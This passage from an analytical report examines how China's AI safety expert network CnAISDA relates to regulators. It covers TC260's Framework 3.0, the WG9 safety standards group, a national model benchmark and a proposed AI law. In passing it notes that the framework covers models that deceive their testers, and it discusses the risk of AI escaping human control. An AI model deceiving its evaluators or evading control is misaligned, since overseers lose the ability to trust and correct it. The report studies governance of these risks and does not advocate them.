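Geopolitechs wrote in September 2025 that academic debates about AI governance seemed to have little effect on Chinese policy. Version 3.0 of TC260's framework suggests that this was too pessimistic, because it covers models that deceive their testers, a risk that concerned safety researchers long before regulators took it up. But regulators may not have got the idea from Chinese universities. TC260 cites industry reports, and on the day it published the framework, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk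 of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings from Anthropic researchers had attracted attention in China. CnAISDA's experts probably helped officials take such warnings seriously, but no public evidence shows how much.

TC260's principle on international cooperation calls for making full use of authoritative and open platforms, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, which was then two months old. This would have been a natural place to mention CnAISDA, which is older and whose main job is to represent China abroad, but the regulator's committee did not mention it.

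### The working group under Zhou Bowen

On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced a working group devoted to AI safety, known as WG9. Until then, a group for emerging technologies had handled the subject along with others such as quantum computing. The new group has five leaders:

| Role | Person | Institution | Member of CnAISDA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes |
| Vice-chair | Wei Kai | CAICT | Yes |
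| Vice-chair | Zhang Zhen | CNCERT | No |
| Vice-chair | Sheng Xiaobao | Third Research Institute of the Ministry of Public Security | No |
| Vice-chair | Hou Yuanwei | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center | No |

CnAISDA named Zhou and Wei among its experts in 2025. A year later, they held two of the five leading posts in the group that drafts China's AI safety standards. This is about as clear a recognised advisory role as the Chinese system offers. It also brings them closer to formal power than their work for CnAISDA does, because regulators can turn the group's standards into requirements.

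The appointments do not show that CnAISDA gained anything. Each man leads the group as a representative of his own institution, and each institution had stronger qualifications than its membership in CnAISDA. The Shanghai laboratory had worked on frontier risks, and CAICT had helped write national standards for years. CnAISDA may have raised Zhou's profile a little, but TC260 had good reason to choose him anyway.

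The appointments also limit what the two of them can do. The other vice-chairs come from cybersecurity and policing bodies, and foreign analysts generally connect Hou's centre with the Ministry of State Security. At the first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks in advance. Four days later, TC260 published its priorities for 2026:

- security grading for uses of AI
- companies' maturity in managing AI security
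- services that imitate human companions
- agents
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information

Work on agents and guardrails could extend to loss of control, but neither loss of control nor biological weapons has its own heading. A new edition of TC260's map of planned standards would be more informative. The group's mandate includes preparing one. The only published edition, from January 2025, still matched the first framework when the group began work.

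CnAISDA's members do not all want the same thing from such a position. In November 2025, CAICT ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to Concordia AI, it gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely soon. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Given his public warnings, Yao would probably have ranked the danger higher. So even if CnAISDA's members dominated a committee, the concerns of its best-known experts might not prevail.

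Zeng Yi also has a separate channel to the regulator. He and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the regulator organises. The report, published in November 2025, called for international emergency procedures, including suspending dangerous experiments and halting model deployment. Concordia AI thought the report might shape the regulator's views, but noticed that official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

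### Other bodies take on the domestic work

The members' positions on WG9 concern standards, one of the two main domestic functions of an AI safety institute. The other is testing models, and the government is arranging for more testing too.

On 13 July 2026, five days before CnAISDA's evening dialogue in Shanghai, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre invited companies and experts to help build a national safety benchmark for AI models. The centre is led by the industry ministry and is not a member of CnAISDA. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reports that the centre considered existing frameworks inadequate and wanted a standard platform for testing.

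The planned benchmark has six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It is meant to cover 31 risks in five categories. The method combines human supervision with stress tests and fuzzing, in which software feeds a model many unexpected inputs. The centre wants to reduce hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. None of the six dimensions is specifically about weapons or loss of control, though some of the 31 risks may be.

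CnAISDA already had two members under the same ministry, and one of them, CAICT, had its own safety benchmark. The ministry's other centre nevertheless started another benchmark and sought partners through an open call. If CnAISDA had been coordinating Chinese evaluation, it would probably have joined or at least shaped this project, but Chen reports no role for it. This may be less significant than it seems, because the benchmark covers industrial compliance rather than the frontier risks that CnAISDA discusses.

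Specialists at the internet regulator also want more testing. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an article on China National Radio's website (央广网), Wang Zhiwei of the regulator's data and technology centre says China still lacks regular expert tests for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of guardrails. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a three-layer assessment system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators carry out spot checks.

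CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory would be obvious choices to do third-party verification. Verification would also give CnAISDA a reason to agree on common tests, since the regulator would presumably not want each verifier to use a different standard. But Li did not name any verifiers, and WG9 is better placed than CnAISDA to write the common tests.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, went furthest in September 2026, when he called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks in the internet regulator's magazine. His choice of publication suggests that both agencies see the subject as a matter for government as well as scholars. China Daily reports that his concerns covered political security, espionage, data, social governance and military affairs. He accused hostile forces of using generative AI to spread political rumours cheaply, and called this a direct threat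 to China's political and ideological security. He also warned that AI makes it faster to find weaknesses in computer systems and write malicious software.

A system built around this list would overlap with CnAISDA's concerns on cyberattacks but would also emphasize political control. It would need secret intelligence and enforcement powers, which universities don't have. Chen's article is a proposal, and the minister's interest in a system does not mean his own ministry will run it. But such an agency would be far more likely to use CnAISDA's members as contractors than to give the work to the network.

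These moves suggest that the government is building a safety institute's domestic functions across several bodies outside the association. TC260 writes the standards, two bodies linked to the industry ministry develop tests, and CNCERT handles emergencies. None of these projects clearly closes the gap between expertise and authority.

### Evidence of influence by the network itself

CnAISDA's members have influence of their own, so only evidence that names the network can show what it adds. Several kinds of such evidence would be fairly convincing, but none was publicly known by December 2026.

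| What would count | The closest thing on record |
|---|---|
| A mandate for CnAISDA in a law or regulation | The revised Cybersecurity Law of October 2025 promises better monitoring and assessment of AI risks, without a role for CnAISDA |
| An evaluation that a ministry commissioned from it | The industry ministry's centre recruited its own partners for the July 2026 benchmark |
| A CnAISDA recommendation that officials cite | Parts of Framework 3.0 resemble the Paris proposals, but its wording on monitoring and warning follows Xi's |
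| A seat on a drafting committee in its own name | Zhou and Wei represent their own institutions on WG9 |
| An official statement that it advises the government | An official of a planning commission centre said that the government supported its founding |

CnAISDA has no known legal mandate or committee seat. This is fairly strong evidence that it has no formal role at home, because a mandate would be public and a committee seat would probably become known. The lack of a cited recommendation is much weaker evidence about whether anyone listens to it, because Chinese experts often advise leaders through confidential reports. CnAISDA could have sent the State Council a memo that nobody outside will read for decades.

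A comprehensive AI law would be the best opportunity to give CnAISDA a mandate. The State Council announced plans for one in 2023, but the legislature has since treated it as less urgent. Two groups of scholars, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and one at the China University of Political Science and Law, have been writing model versions. Neither institution belongs to CnAISDA. In 2026 both groups published articles that explicitly discuss extreme risks. Zhou Hui, who leads the Academy group, wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development or deployment of an AI system that threatens human survival. The State Council would then need an institution to tell it when a system posed such a threat. A law that gave CnAISDA this task would provide the advisory role it now lacks, though the government could just as easily give the task to CNCERT or CAICT.
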